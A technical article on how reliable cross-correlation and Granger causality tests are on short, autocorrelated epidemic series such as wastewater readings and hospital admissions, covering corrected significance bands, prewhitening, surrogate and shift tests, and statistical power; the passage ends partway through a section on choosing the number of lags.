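# The reliability of Granger causality and cross-correlation tests on short time series in epidemic forecasting

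## What lead-lag tests measure and why epidemic series strain them

Cross-correlation and the Granger causality test are statistical methods for assessing whether changes in one time series tend to come before changes in another. Epidemiologists use both to look for early warnings. For example, a health agency might use a year of weekly data, or 52 pairs of values, to test whether the concentration of a respiratory virus in a city's wastewater changes before the number of hospital admissions with the virus. It should, because infected people shed virus into the sewers from early in the illness, and the minority who become seriously ill reach hospital some days later. If the lead is long enough, this week's wastewater reading can help the agency plan next week's hospital beds.

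Admissions are the *target series* here, the series to forecast. Wastewater is the *indicator*, which forecasters hope will move earlier, and the *lead time* is how much earlier it moves.

### Cross-correlation

The natural first step is to slide one curve along the other and look for the best fit. The *cross-correlation function* (CCF) puts a number on the fit at every shift. Write $x_t$ for the indicator and $y_t$ for the target in week $t$, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and $n$ weeks in all. For a shift of $k \ge 0$ weeks,

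$$r(k)=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(x_t-\bar x)(y_{t+k}-\bar y)}{s_x\,s_y}.$$

At $k=0$ the cross-correlation is the ordinary correlation. At $k=2$ it pairs each wastewater reading with admissions two weeks later, so a peak in the correlation at that lag suggests that wastewater leads by two weeks. For negative $k$ it pairs admissions with later wastewater readings, so a peak suggests that admissions lead.

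Kass's lecture notes, *Bivariate Time Series*, derive the CCF for a target that is a delayed copy of the indicator plus unrelated noise, $y_t=\beta x_{t-\ell}+w_t$. The CCF then has the same shape as the indicator's *autocorrelation* (the correlation of a series with its own past values), shifted by $\ell$ weeks and scaled down by the noise. If the noise has as much variance as the copied part, the true lead is two weeks, and the indicator's autocorrelation is 0.9 at one week and 0.81 at two, the CCF is 0.71 at the true lead, 0.64 at one week and at three, and 0.57 with no shift. The peak is broad, so a little noise can move its top. In *Multi-source COVID-19 surveillance in Fujian, China*, the correlation between two measures of test positivity was 0.931 with one of them a week ahead and 0.925 with no shift, a difference the paper rightly calls negligible.

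Anyone comparing published leads has to check each study's sign convention. In *Early detection of pertussis related activity by wastewater surveillance*, a study of whooping cough in Osaka, a positive lag means that the indicator leads, whereas a negative lag means the same in the Fujian study. Kass uses one convention in his definition and the other in the derivation that follows it.

These tests assume that the series are *stationary*, meaning that their mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. Otherwise, the sample mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s_x$ describe only the stretch of data the analyst happened to have. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, early users of correlation had puzzled over odd results such as a positive correlation between murders in the UK and membership of the Church of England, which the statistician Udny Yule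 traced to nonstationarity in 1926.

The null hypothesis of a cross-correlation test is that the true correlation at a given shift is zero. Software commonly draws a significance band at $\pm1.96/\sqrt n$, which is $\pm0.27$ for 52 weeks of data. That band assumes that at least one of the series has no autocorrelation, and two autocorrelated series will cross it by chance far more often than one time in twenty. If the test still rejects the null after the analyst accounts for autocorrelation, the two series depend on each other. Under the Common Cause Principle, as described in Yuan and Shou's *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, this means that either one causes the other or something else drives both. The correlation does not show which is true, or whether wastewater data would improve a forecast of next week's admissions that already uses past admissions.

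### The Granger test

That second gap matters a good deal in practice, because this week's admissions usually predict next week's fairly well. An agency that already has admissions data needs to know what the indicator adds to a forecast based on them.

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, built a definition of cause on exactly this comparison. One series causes another, in his sense, if we can predict the second better with all available information than with all of that information except the first series. Nobody has all available information, so he cut the definition down to a specified set of series and to linear prediction. The standard tool is now the *vector autoregression* (VAR), a regression of each series on the past values of all the series. *grangersearch* (2026), which presents software for running Granger tests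 in bulk, gives the two-series version:

$$y_t=a_0+a_1y_{t-1}+\dots+a_py_{t-p}+b_1x_{t-1}+\dots+b_px_{t-p}+u_t$$

$$x_t=c_0+c_1x_{t-1}+\dots+c_px_{t-p}+d_1y_{t-1}+\dots+d_py_{t-p}+v_t$$

Here $p$ is the *lag order*, the number of past values that the regression includes, and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are unpredictable errors. To test whether wastewater helps to predict admissions, the analyst needs only the top equation and fits it twice. The *full* regression is the equation as it stands. The *restricted* regression drops every $x$ term, so that admissions have only their own past to go on. Each fit leaves a residual sum of squares, $RSS_F$ for the full regression and $RSS_R$ for the restricted one, and the test statistic compares them:

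$$F=\frac{(RSS_R-RSS_F)/p}{RSS_F/(T-2p-1)},$$

where $T$ is the number of weeks that enter the regression. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_p$ are all zero. If that holds, and the errors behave, $F$ follows approximately an F-distribution with $p$ and $T-2p-1$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose the agency chooses $p=2$. The first two weeks lack a full history, so $T=50$, and the full regression has five coefficients, which leaves 45 degrees of freedom. If the residual sum of squares is 100 for the restricted regression and 85 for the full one, then $F=(15/2)/(85/45)\approx3.97$. A useless indicator would produce an $F$ at least that large about 2.6% of the time, so the agency rejects the null at the usual 5% level.

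The test shows that, over these 52 weeks and in a linear model with two lags, past wastewater readings reduced the error in predicting admissions by more than chance would readily explain. Granger called this property "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D", where D is the set of series in the analysis. He warned in the same paper that leaving out a third series that drives both of the others can create a spurious cause. Here the third series is infections, which drive both wastewater readings and admissions, so disinfecting the sewers would wipe out the wastewater reading without reducing admissions.

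*Predicting Hospitalizations for Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Akiki, Hemade and Slim, 2026) analyses weekly data from all 50 US states between January 2021 and February 2025. It reports significant Granger tests for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, and concludes that it is the first study "to establish a causal relationship" between wastewater loads and hospitalizations for the two diseases. A Granger test cannot establish causation in the ordinary sense. Influenza had the highest correlation of the three diseases, 0.93, with an apparent lead of two weeks, but the Granger test found no predictive relation. These results are compatible because wastewater can track hospitalizations closely and still add little to a forecast based on past hospitalizations. The test may also have failed to reject because the data were too few or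 too noisy to reveal a real effect.

Granger tests sometimes reject the null hypothesis in both directions. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)*, a study of a city of one million people, found that the virus concentration in sewage helped predict diagnoses ($F=8.0$) and that diagnoses helped predict the concentration ($F=3.4$, $p=0.0015$). Granger called this pattern feedback. But diagnosing people does not add virus to sewage, so each series probably carries some information about the course of infections that the other lacks.

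### False positives and power

How far a significant result can be trusted depends on the test's false positive rate and its power. The *false positive rate* is how often the test gives a significant result when no relation exists. Testing at the 5% level keeps this rate at 5% only if the test's assumptions hold. *Power* is how often the test detects a relation that does exist, and it depends on the strength of the relation, the amount of noise and the length of the series.

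In his notes, Kass simulated 1,000 time steps in which the target depended on the indicator's previous value with a coefficient of 0.5. The regression estimated the coefficient at 0.496, with a standard error of 0.012, and the same regression run backwards gave a coefficient that chance could easily explain ($p=0.23$). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so with 50 steps this one would be about 0.05. A coefficient of 0.5 would still be clearly significant, but a coefficient of 0.1 would reach significance in a little under half of all attempts, compared with almost every attempt at 1,000 steps.

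Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. If an agency screens 100 candidate indicators, ten of them truly useful, with 50% power and a 5% false positive rate, it will keep on average five useful indicators and 4.5 useless ones. If violated assumptions raise the false positive rate to 30%, it will still keep five useful indicators on average, but also 27 useless ones.

### What epidemic data look like

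Kass's simulated series fluctuate around a fixed mean for a thousand steps. Surveillance series are usually much shorter, often a few dozen weekly points, and cover one or a few epidemic waves, such as the two in the Fujian data.

Epidemic waves make case series non-stationary. Each infected person infects others, so case numbers grow and later shrink by a roughly constant factor each week, and the mean during a surge differs greatly from the mean in a trough. Two unrelated series that each rise and fall once can easily look related. Steady exponential growth also contains almost no evidence about lead time. If wastewater levels and admissions both grow by 50% a week, then moving one curve by two weeks has the same effect as multiplying it by 2.25, which does not change its correlation with the other. The evidence comes mainly from changes in the growth rate, such as those around a peak,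 so a year with one wave provides little of it.

So for questions of timing, the agency's sample is much smaller than 52. Yuan and Shou call the general difficulty an "n-of-one problem" because the points in an autocorrelated series depend on each other, so a single pair of series amounts to a single trial. They compare it to testing whether diabetes and vision loss are associated by examining one patient.

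Measurement also changes during an epidemic. Reported case numbers depend heavily on how many people seek a test, as *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* points out, which is one reason to use wastewater data. But wastewater measurements drift too. In the German data of *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, which run from July 2022 to January 2024, hospitalizations peaked at the end of September 2022, while the viral load in wastewater peaked in December 2023. The two curves rose and fell together, but the ratio between them changed, and a regression with fixed coefficients can only average over such a change.

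Laboratories and hospitals also take days or weeks to send in their results, so counts by date of test tend to fall in the latest week whether or not the epidemic is receding. An analyst who downloads the file a year later won't see this effect, because the missing reports will have arrived.

### Three kinds of lead

*Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a review from the UK Health Security Agency, is centrally concerned with how completed data differ from the data available in real time. It distinguishes three kinds of lead. An *association lead* is one found by aligning two completed series. A *predictive lead* exists when the indicator improves forecasts of the target on data not used to fit the model. An *operational lead* is the predictive lead that remains after reporting delays and data revisions.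 If an indicator runs two weeks ahead of admissions but takes a week to reach the surveillance system, its lead in practice is one week.

Delays in the target series instead lengthen the indicator's lead. In an early wastewater study cited by Mellor and colleagues, Peccia and colleagues found a longer lead over positive COVID-19 tests when they dated the tests by public report rather than by specimen collection. An agency that receives test results late gains more from a prompt indicator.

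A peak in the CCF is evidence only of an association lead. The Osaka study described its cross-correlations as evidence of timing, not of causality or validated forecasting. The Granger test goes further by testing whether the indicator adds information beyond the target's own past. But the analyst computes $F$ on the same weeks used to fit the coefficients, so the test does not establish a predictive lead. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that Granger was disappointed that others used his concept mainly for tests within the sample, when he had meant it for forecasting new data.

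Mellor and colleagues attach ten recommendations to the distinction, four about reporting and six about analysis.

| | Recommendation | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the mechanism that should produce a lead | A coincidence passes for a warning |
| 2 | Describe the people behind each series and how far the groups overlap | The lead reflects a difference between groups, such as age |
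| 3 | Report delays and later revisions | The lead shrinks in live use |
| 4 | State whether one person can count once or repeatedly | The lead is an artefact of counting |
| 5 | Keep to the target's time step and geography | Interpolated values inflate the agreement |
| 6 | Evaluate several periods separately | An average hides times when the lead vanished |
| 7 | Smooth only with data available at the time | Future values leak into the past |
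| 8 | Choose logs, rates or growth rates to suit the infection process | Real leads stay hidden, or analysts pick the most flattering version |
| 9 | Carry uncertainty through to the lead time | A single number suggests unwarranted confidence |
| 10 | Compare forecasts on new data with a baseline that lacks the indicator | The lead has no practical use |

New hospital admissions run ahead of the number of occupied beds in every epidemic because patients stay for a while after they arrive. A cross-correlation function will therefore show a lead, and its length depends on how long patients stay. The bed count is the admissions series spread out over time, so the admissions figures contain no separate early signal.

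Current practice falls short of this list in several ways. Many retrospective evaluations stop at an association lead. Methods for estimating lead times range from elaborate statistical models to looking at a graph. Analysts often work from finalised data, which yields what the review calls a "best case" lead time. Papers commonly report uncertainty for the correlation but give the lead time, which a hospital would plan around, as a single number. However, Mellor and colleagues chose their examples without a systematic search and did not count how many studies share each fault. They support their recommendations with reasoning and simulated epidemics.

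## Cross-correlation between autocorrelated series

Suppose the agency plots the CCF for its 52 weeks of data and finds a correlation of 0.45 between wastewater readings and admissions two weeks later. That is well outside the usual band of $\pm0.27$, but it is weaker evidence of a lead than it appears, because the band does not account for autocorrelation. Both series are autocorrelated, since weeks with many infections tend to follow one another. Random walks and epidemic waves make the problem worse, but it also occurs in stationary series, where the size of the error is easy to calculate.

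### Why the usual band is too narrow

The sample cross-correlation of two unrelated series is zero on average but almost never exactly zero. The width of the band should depend on how much the sample values vary. If we rescale both series to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $r(k)$ is roughly the average of the $n$ products $x_t\,y_{t+k}$. If these products are independent, their average has variance $1/n$, which gives the usual band.

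Autocorrelation makes the products depend on each other. If wastewater and admissions both happen to be above average this week, they will probably both be above average next week, so two positive products in a row are only slightly better evidence than one. For unrelated series, the covariance between two products $u$ weeks apart is $\rho_x(u)\rho_y(u)$, where $\rho_x(u)$ and $\rho_y(u)$ are the two autocorrelations at $u$ weeks. Adding up these covariances gives

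$$\operatorname{Var}\,r(k)\approx\frac1n\left[1+2\sum_{u=1}^{\infty}\rho_x(u)\,\rho_y(u)\right].$$

The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out in 1935 that the variance depends on autocorrelation in this way.

The simplest model of autocorrelation is the first-order autoregressive series, $x_t=\phi_x x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, in which each value is a fraction $\phi_x$ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Its autocorrelation at $u$ weeks is $\phi_x^u$. With two such series the sum is geometric, and the formula becomes

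$$\operatorname{Var}\,r(k)\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac{1+\phi_x\phi_y}{1-\phi_x\phi_y}.$$

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\phi_x\phi_y}{1+\phi_x\phi_y}.$$

If $\phi=0.8$ in both of the agency's series, the product of the two coefficients is 0.64 and $n_{\text{eff}}=52\times0.36/1.64\approx11$. The standard deviation of the cross-correlation is then 0.30 and the correct band is $\pm0.58$, so the agency's 0.45 lies inside it. Unrelated series would produce a correlation at least that strong about 13% of the time, and would fall outside the usual band of $\pm0.27$ about 36% of the time.

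The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of series, all 52 weeks long.

| $\phi_x$ | $\phi_y$ | Effective observations | Correct band | False positive rate with the usual band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 52 | ±0.27 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 43 | ±0.30 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | ±0.40 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 11 | ±0.58 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | ±0.84 | 53% |

The figures for strong autocorrelation are approximate. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2022), in *On the impact of serial dependence on penalized regression methods*, derived an approximate distribution for the correlation between two unrelated first-order series and compared it with simulations. Their formula contains the same factor and gives 35% for the agency's example. With 50 points, the formula matched the simulations well for $\phi$ up to 0.6, but at 0.9 and above it overestimated how often large correlations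 occur. The 53% in the last row is therefore probably too high.

Longer series do not lower the false positive rate, because both bands shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With ten years of weekly data, the usual band would still give a false positive 36% of the time. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, confirmed this in simulations with series as long as 2,048 points.

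The usual band can also be too wide. If one series has positive autocorrelation and the other negative, the product $\phi_x\phi_y$ is negative and the effective sample size exceeds $n$. Cliff and colleagues simulated 512 points with coefficients of 0.3 and −0.8, for which the formula gives an effective sample size of about 835. When they made one series weakly influence the other, the ordinary test detected the influence in 4.9% of trials, no better than chance, and a test based on the effective sample size detected it in 15.7%.

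In practice the agency has to estimate $\phi$ from the same 52 weeks. If the true value is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, and estimates from short series also tend to be too low. If the agency estimated 0.7 for both series, it would calculate a band of $\pm0.46$ and have a false positive rate of about 12%, which is much lower than 36% but still more than twice the rate it intended.

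### Prewhitening

Because the variance formula contains the product of the two autocorrelations, removing the autocorrelation from just one series is enough to make the usual band correct. Prewhitening does this in four steps:

1. Fit an autoregression to the indicator. For a first-order series this means estimating $\phi_x$.
2. Replace the indicator with the residuals of that regression, $\tilde x_t=x_t-\hat\phi_x x_{t-1}$. If the model is right, the residuals have no autocorrelation.
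3. Apply the same filter, with the same coefficient, to the target: $\tilde y_t=y_t-\hat\phi_x y_{t-1}$.
4. Compute the CCF of $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ and compare it with $\pm1.96/\sqrt n$.

The filtered target is usually still autocorrelated, which does no harm. Applying the same filter to both series preserves the relation between them. If the target is a delayed copy of the indicator plus noise, as in Kass's derivation, filtering both sides gives $\tilde y_t=\beta\tilde x_{t-\ell}+\tilde w_t$, with the same $\beta$ and the same lead $\ell$.

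Prewhitening also sharpens the peak. In the earlier example, the raw CCF was 0.71 at the true lead and 0.64 on either side. After prewhitening, the expected correlation is zero at every shift except the true one. The height of the remaining spike depends on the noise. If the noise has the same autocorrelation as the indicator, the spike stays at 0.71, far above the band at 0.27. If the noise is independent from week to week, as laboratory error might be, the filter removes most of the slow variation that carried the signal and amplifies the noise, so the spike drops to 0.31. With 52 weeks of data, the agency would then detect it only about 60% of the time, even if it knew which shift to test.

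Autocorrelation can greatly increase false positives. Among pairs of unrelated first-order autoregressive series of 100 points, with $\phi$ of at least 0.8 in both, about 90% have three or more cross-correlations outside the usual band. Fewer than two of the roughly 33 lags should fall outside it by chance. Prewhitening reduces the number to about what is expected by chance.

Prewhitening also tolerates estimation error fairly well for series this simple. When the agency estimates 0.7 and the true value is 0.8, the filter leaves an autocorrelation of about 0.12 at one week in the indicator. The false positive rate is then about 6%, compared with 12% for the corrected band with the same error. The rates differ because the variance formula multiplies the two series' autocorrelations. The product of two small leftover autocorrelations is close to zero, whereas an error in a large $\phi$ has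 a large effect on the calculated band.

### When prewhitening fails

Problems arise when the autocorrelation is more complicated than the model in step 1 allows. To create such series, Cliff and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated first-order series of 512 points and passed each one through a low-pass filter, which smooths out fast fluctuations and so increases autocorrelation. One type of filter (finite impulse response) took a weighted average of a limited number of recent values, as a seven-day moving average of case counts does. The other (infinite impulse response) also used its own past output. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting and counted how many gave a significant result at the 5% level.

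Without correction, the ordinary test gave false positives in more than 15% of trials with the stronger filters. Cliff and colleagues then tried four kinds of prewhitening. Two used fixed, simple models, and in the other two the model's size was chosen from the data, with up to 200 autoregressive coefficients. Only a flexible model with both autoregressive and moving-average terms helped noticeably, and only on series from the first type of filter. In nearly every other case, the false positive rate was as high as without prewhitening, or higher.

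A strong low-pass filter removes nearly all the fast variation from a series. To turn the result back into uncorrelated noise, the prewhitening filter has to amplify the little that remains by exactly the right amount at each frequency. That takes many coefficients, each estimated with some error.

Cliff and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They paired brain-scan series of 800 time points from different people and different brain regions, so that no real relation could exist. After the smoothing routine in that field, a standard correlation test gave false positives in 41.8% of 1,000 pairs. Prewhitening with an autoregressive model raised the rate to over 88%. A test that used the effective sample size gave 4.7%.

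They conclude that prewhitening is not worth doing and that analysts should adjust the test instead. The evidence for this is strong for heavily smoothed series but weaker for raw weekly counts, because an unsmoothed series may be close to first-order, in which case a simple filter works well. However, 52 points are rarely enough to tell whether a series is close to first-order. An agency can at least check the residuals from step 2 for remaining autocorrelation and avoid smoothing the data before the test.

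### Corrected Granger tests

Autocorrelation can also affect the Granger test, even though the test's regression includes the target's past values and so in effect prewhitens the target. The F-test assumes that the errors are independent, and with limited data the regression may leave some autocorrelation in them.

Cliff and colleagues repeated their experiment with Granger tests on 512 points, choosing the number of lags with a standard automatic method. False positives again increased with the strength of the filter. The false positive rate also climbed steadily as the number of lags of the indicator rose from 1 to 200. Longer series lowered the rate, unlike with simple correlations, but in their example the ordinary tests needed about 100,000 points to reach the right rate. In the brain-scan data, a standard large-sample Granger test gave false positives in 16.9% of unrelated pairs with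 automatically chosen lags and in 66% with 100 lags. Prewhitening the data before testing raised these figures to 90.5% and 83.3%.

Their corrected test splits the Granger statistic into one partial correlation for each lag of the indicator. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after a regression has removed the influence of others. With $p$ lags of each series, the test works as follows for each lag $j$ from 1 to $p$:

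1. Regress the target $y_t$ on its own $p$ past values and on the indicator's lags before $j$, and keep the residuals.
2. Regress $x_{t-j}$ on the same variables and keep those residuals too.
3. Calculate an effective sample size $\eta_j$ from the autocorrelations of the two sets of residuals, and subtract the number of variables in the regression plus two. The result, $n_j=\eta_j-(p+j-1)-2$, is the effective degrees of freedom for that lag.

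If the indicator has no predictive value, the ratio $RSS_F/RSS_R$ behaves like a product of $p$ independent random numbers, each from a beta distribution with parameters $n_j/2$ and $1/2$. The analyst simulates many such products, and the p-value is the share no larger than the observed ratio.

In the agency's earlier Granger test, the ratio was $85/100=0.85$, with two lags and 50 usable weeks. If the residuals have no autocorrelation, the corrected test gives a p-value of 2.6%, the same as the F-test. If autocorrelation in the residuals cuts the effective sample size to 25, the p-value for the same ratio is 20%.

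The correction reduced the false positive rates in the brain-scan data to 5.5% and 6.5%. Its derivation assumes stationary series, linear relations and normally distributed noise, and it uses an approximate formula for the effective sample size. It also leaves few degrees of freedom when series are short. With four lags and 11 effective observations, the last partial correlation would have two. Cliff and colleagues had to limit the indicator to one lag in their tests with many series because the effective sample size otherwise approached zero. Their shortest simulated series had 512 points, equivalent to almost ten years of weekly surveillance, so the results do not show how the correction performs on a single year of data.

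### Surrogate series

Another approach is to build the comparison from the data themselves and avoid a formula for the variance. The analyst makes many surrogate versions of one series, say admissions, which keep its autocorrelation but have no link to wastewater. If the real admissions series correlates more strongly with wastewater than nearly all the surrogates do, chance is an unlikely explanation. With $N$ surrogates, of which $N_{\ge}$ correlate at least as strongly as the real series, the p-value is

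$$p=\frac{N_{\ge}+1}{N+1}.$$

The smallest possible value is therefore $1/(N+1)$, and a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates.

The reliability of a surrogate test depends on how the analyst makes the surrogates. The simplest way is to shuffle the weeks at random, which some popular software does by default, but shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. In Yuan and Shou's simulations of unrelated populations, shuffled surrogates led to false positives in 30% to 92% of cases. There are better methods, each with its own assumptions.

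**Phase randomisation** makes a surrogate series by using a Fourier transform to write the original as a sum of sine waves, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding them up again. The waves keep their sizes, so the surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original. The method assumes a stationary series with normally distributed values, in which future values depend linearly on past ones. When this held in Yuan and Shou's simulations, the false positive rate was 4%. For random walks, which are not stationary, it was 21%.

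Weekly admissions are often far from normally distributed, with long quiet periods and short, steep surges. A common variant adjusts the surrogates to also match the original's distribution of values. This works if the data are a distorted version of a normally distributed series, such as its exponential, but may fail otherwise. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, found excess false positives with this variant in several simulated systems whose values were not normally distributed.

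In theory, phase randomisation can produce any number of different surrogates, but those made from a short series are less varied than this suggests. In a first-order autoregressive series with $\phi=0.8$ and 52 points, the three slowest sine waves carry well over half of the variance on average. The surrogates therefore differ mostly in the random positions of these three waves, and generating 10,000 of them instead of 100 adds no information about how the series might otherwise have behaved.

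The analyst can also make surrogates by shifting the whole series in time. A circular shift moves the first $d$ values to the end. *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing* compares several such methods and describes drawing $d$ at random from between 5% and 95% of the series' length. For 52 weeks, that leaves 47 possible surrogates, many of them nearly identical because shifting an autocorrelated series by 12 weeks or by 13 makes little difference. A circular shift also joins the last week to the first, so if the series began in a trough and ended in a surge, the surrogate contains a jump that never occurred.

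The *truncated time-shift test* avoids the jump by cutting $r$ weeks from each end of the wastewater series. The analyst then slides the admissions series past what is left, from $r$ weeks early to $r$ weeks late, which gives $2r+1$ alignments, including the true one. Let $B$ be the number of alignments, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as strong as the true one's. The test uses $B/(r+1)$ as the p-value. Using $B/(2r+1)$ can give up to twice the intended rate of false positives, because neighbouring alignments are not independent.

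Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou independently proved that this version never exceeds the intended rate, provided that one of the series is stationary. In the simplest case of Harris's proof, the correlations at successive shifts form a long stationary sequence. A position in this sequence is a peak if its value is higher than all others within $r$ steps on either side. Two peaks must therefore be more than $r$ steps apart, so any stretch of $r+1$ positions contains at most one. Because the sequence is stationary, every position has the same chance of being a peak, which is at most $1/(r+1)$. The argument needs no assumption about the form of the autocorrelation, the distribution of the data or the way the analyst measures correlation.

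Harris tried the test on 1,000 unrelated pairs of autocorrelated yes-or-no series, each 300 steps long, with $r=19$. It gave 10 false positives (1%) and detected 869 of 1,000 pairs with a real link.

Yuan and Shou compared this test with several others on ten kinds of unrelated series, eight of which were stationary or appeared to be. The others included phase-based surrogates, circular shifts and a t-test that, like the effective sample size, uses the two autocorrelation functions to estimate the variance of the correlation. Only the truncated test kept its false positive rate at or below 5% in every stationary system. Some of those systems, such as sine waves with noise of changing strength, were deliberately difficult, so the failures show that the other methods have no general guarantee, but not that they usually fail.

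The test loses power as a result, and for short series the loss is severe. To reach significance at the 5% level, $r$ must be at least 19, which removes 38 points. The agency would be left with 14 of its 52 weeks, and over those 14 weeks the correlation at the true alignment would have to be stronger than at all 38 others. If it used the naive p-value $B/(2r+1)$, it could set $r=10$ and keep 32 weeks, but the false positive rate could then be as high as 9%.

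The agency also needs to know the lead in advance, because the analyst has to shift one series by that amount before starting the test. Wastewater is supposed to run ahead, so the strongest correlation should occur at some shift other than zero. Choosing the lead that gives the highest correlation in the same data would invalidate the result, so the lead has to come from elsewhere, such as clinical data on the delay between infection and admission or an earlier study in another city. In one of Yuan and Shou's simulated systems, the true delay was two steps. Power exceeded 80% if the analyst assumed two steps but was unacceptably low if the analyst assumed zero or four.

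An analyst who can only narrow the lead to a range may test each value in it against a stricter threshold. With $m$ candidate leads, $r$ must be at least $m/0.05-1$. In the simulated system, testing all five delays from zero to four with $r=99$ restored the power to 88%. But $r=99$ removes 198 points, so the agency would lose nearly four years of weekly data.

Yuan and Shou also warn that their test, like most surrogate methods, is generally unsuitable for Granger tests. A shifted series has no link with either wastewater or past admissions, but under the Granger null hypothesis the indicator can be related to past admissions, as long as it adds no predictive information to them.

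**Seasonal surrogates.** Influenza admissions and many other winter phenomena rise and fall together every year, including unrelated ones. To test whether two series are related beyond their shared season, the analyst can estimate an average seasonal curve, subtract it from one series, randomise the remainder by shifting it in time or scrambling its phases, and add the curve back. Yuan and Shou prove a general version of this for series that consist of a fixed trend plus a stationary part. For a seasonal curve, the method assumes that the season has the same timing and size every year and that only the deviations are random, so a year with an early or unusually large epidemic violates the assumption.

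The method also needs several years of data. With a single year, the average seasonal curve is the series itself, and subtracting it leaves nothing to randomise. An alternative is to keep each year whole and shuffle which year of admissions is paired with which year of wastewater. Three years allow only six pairings, including the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below $1/6$. Four years allow 24, which lowers the minimum to 0.042. The analyst must also assume that the years are interchangeable, which is hard to defend for COVID-19 because the population had much less immunity at the start of 2021 than in 2024.

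## The Granger test with few observations

Because shifted surrogates do not suit the Granger test, most analysts rely on the regression's F-test. Its reliability depends on how far the number of observations exceeds the number of coefficients in the regression. Suppose for now that wastewater levels and admissions are both stationary, with no trends or epidemic waves. Even then, most analysts try to estimate much more from 52 weeks of data than the data can support.

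### What each lag costs

In a VAR of two series with $p$ lags and an intercept, each equation has $2p+1$ coefficients. The first $p$ weeks lack a full history and drop out, so 52 weeks leave $52-p$ usable observations and $51-3p$ residual degrees of freedom. Each additional lag removes three degrees of freedom. At 17 lags, the equation has 35 coefficients for 35 usable weeks and fits any data perfectly. Adding series also adds coefficients, since each equation has $kp+1$ of them when there are $k$ series. If the agency added web searches and school absences to wastewater and admissions and used four lags, each equation would have 17 coefficients to estimate from 48 weeks.

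Extra coefficients always reduce the error within the sample, even when the indicator is useless. The indicator's contribution can be measured by the share of the restricted regression's squared error that it removes, $(RSS_R-RSS_F)/RSS_R$. The table gives the average share that a useless indicator removes by chance from 52 weeks of data, and the smallest share that is significant at the 5% level in the F-test.

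| Lags | Coefficients | Residual degrees of freedom | Average share removed by a useless indicator | Smallest significant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 48 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 9 | 39 | 9% | 21% |
| 8 | 17 | 27 | 23% | 41% |

In the agency's earlier test with two lags, adding wastewater data reduced the error by 15%, only a little above the threshold for significance. With four lags, the same reduction would not have been significant.

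### Power

Suppose wastewater really does help, and that in the long run it explains 5% of the variance that past admissions leave unexplained. This would reduce the typical forecast error by about 2.5%. The chance of detecting it depends mainly on the *noncentrality parameter*, which measures how far a real effect shifts the test statistic away from its distribution under the null hypothesis:

$$\lambda=T\,\frac{\sigma_R^2-\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

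where $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the true error variances of the restricted and full regressions. A 5% share gives $\lambda=T/19$, or 2.7 for 52 weeks. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, use a closely related measure of strength, $\ln(\sigma_R^2/\sigma_F^2)$, which is 0.051 here. Multiplying it by the number of weeks gives almost the same $\lambda$.

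If the indicator has an effect, $p$ times the F-statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom and this $\lambda$. With one lag and 52 weeks of data, the test has about 38% power, so the agency would miss a useful indicator more often than it would detect one.

| Share of remaining variance explained | Power, 52 weeks, 1 lag | 2 lags | 4 lags | Weeks for 80% power, 1 lag | 4 lags |
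|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 30% | 22% | 149 | 227 |
| 10% | 67% | 57% | 45% | 71 | 107 |
| 20% | 95% | 91% | 84% | 31 | 48 |

Power falls as the number of lags rises because the calculation holds the total contribution fixed. If the first lag carries all the information, the other three add only noise, but a regression with one lag may miss most of the information if it is in the fourth. The chi-square approximation also slightly overstates power, especially for short series with many lags, because it treats the error variance as known.

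A non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against an indicator of modest value. In the earlier example of 100 candidate indicators, tests with 22% power would keep on average only about two of the ten useful ones, along with 4.5 useless ones.

Even when an indicator is useful, a significant result from a low-powered test exaggerates its value. With four lags and 52 weeks of data, wastewater has to remove at least 21% of the error to reach significance, so if its true contribution is 5%, every significant estimate is at least four times too large. Significant coefficient estimates are also inflated, averaging about 1.6 times the true coefficient with one lag and 38% power. An agency that adopts an indicator because its test was significant should expect it to perform worse the following year, even if the epidemic and the sewers don't change.

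### Choosing the number of lags

The agency rarely knows the right number of lags in advance. Most analysts let an information criterion choose it. For a VAR with $q$ series, the criterion for $p$ lags is

$$IC(p)=\ln|\hat\Sigma_p|+\frac{c_T}{T}\,p\,q^2.$$

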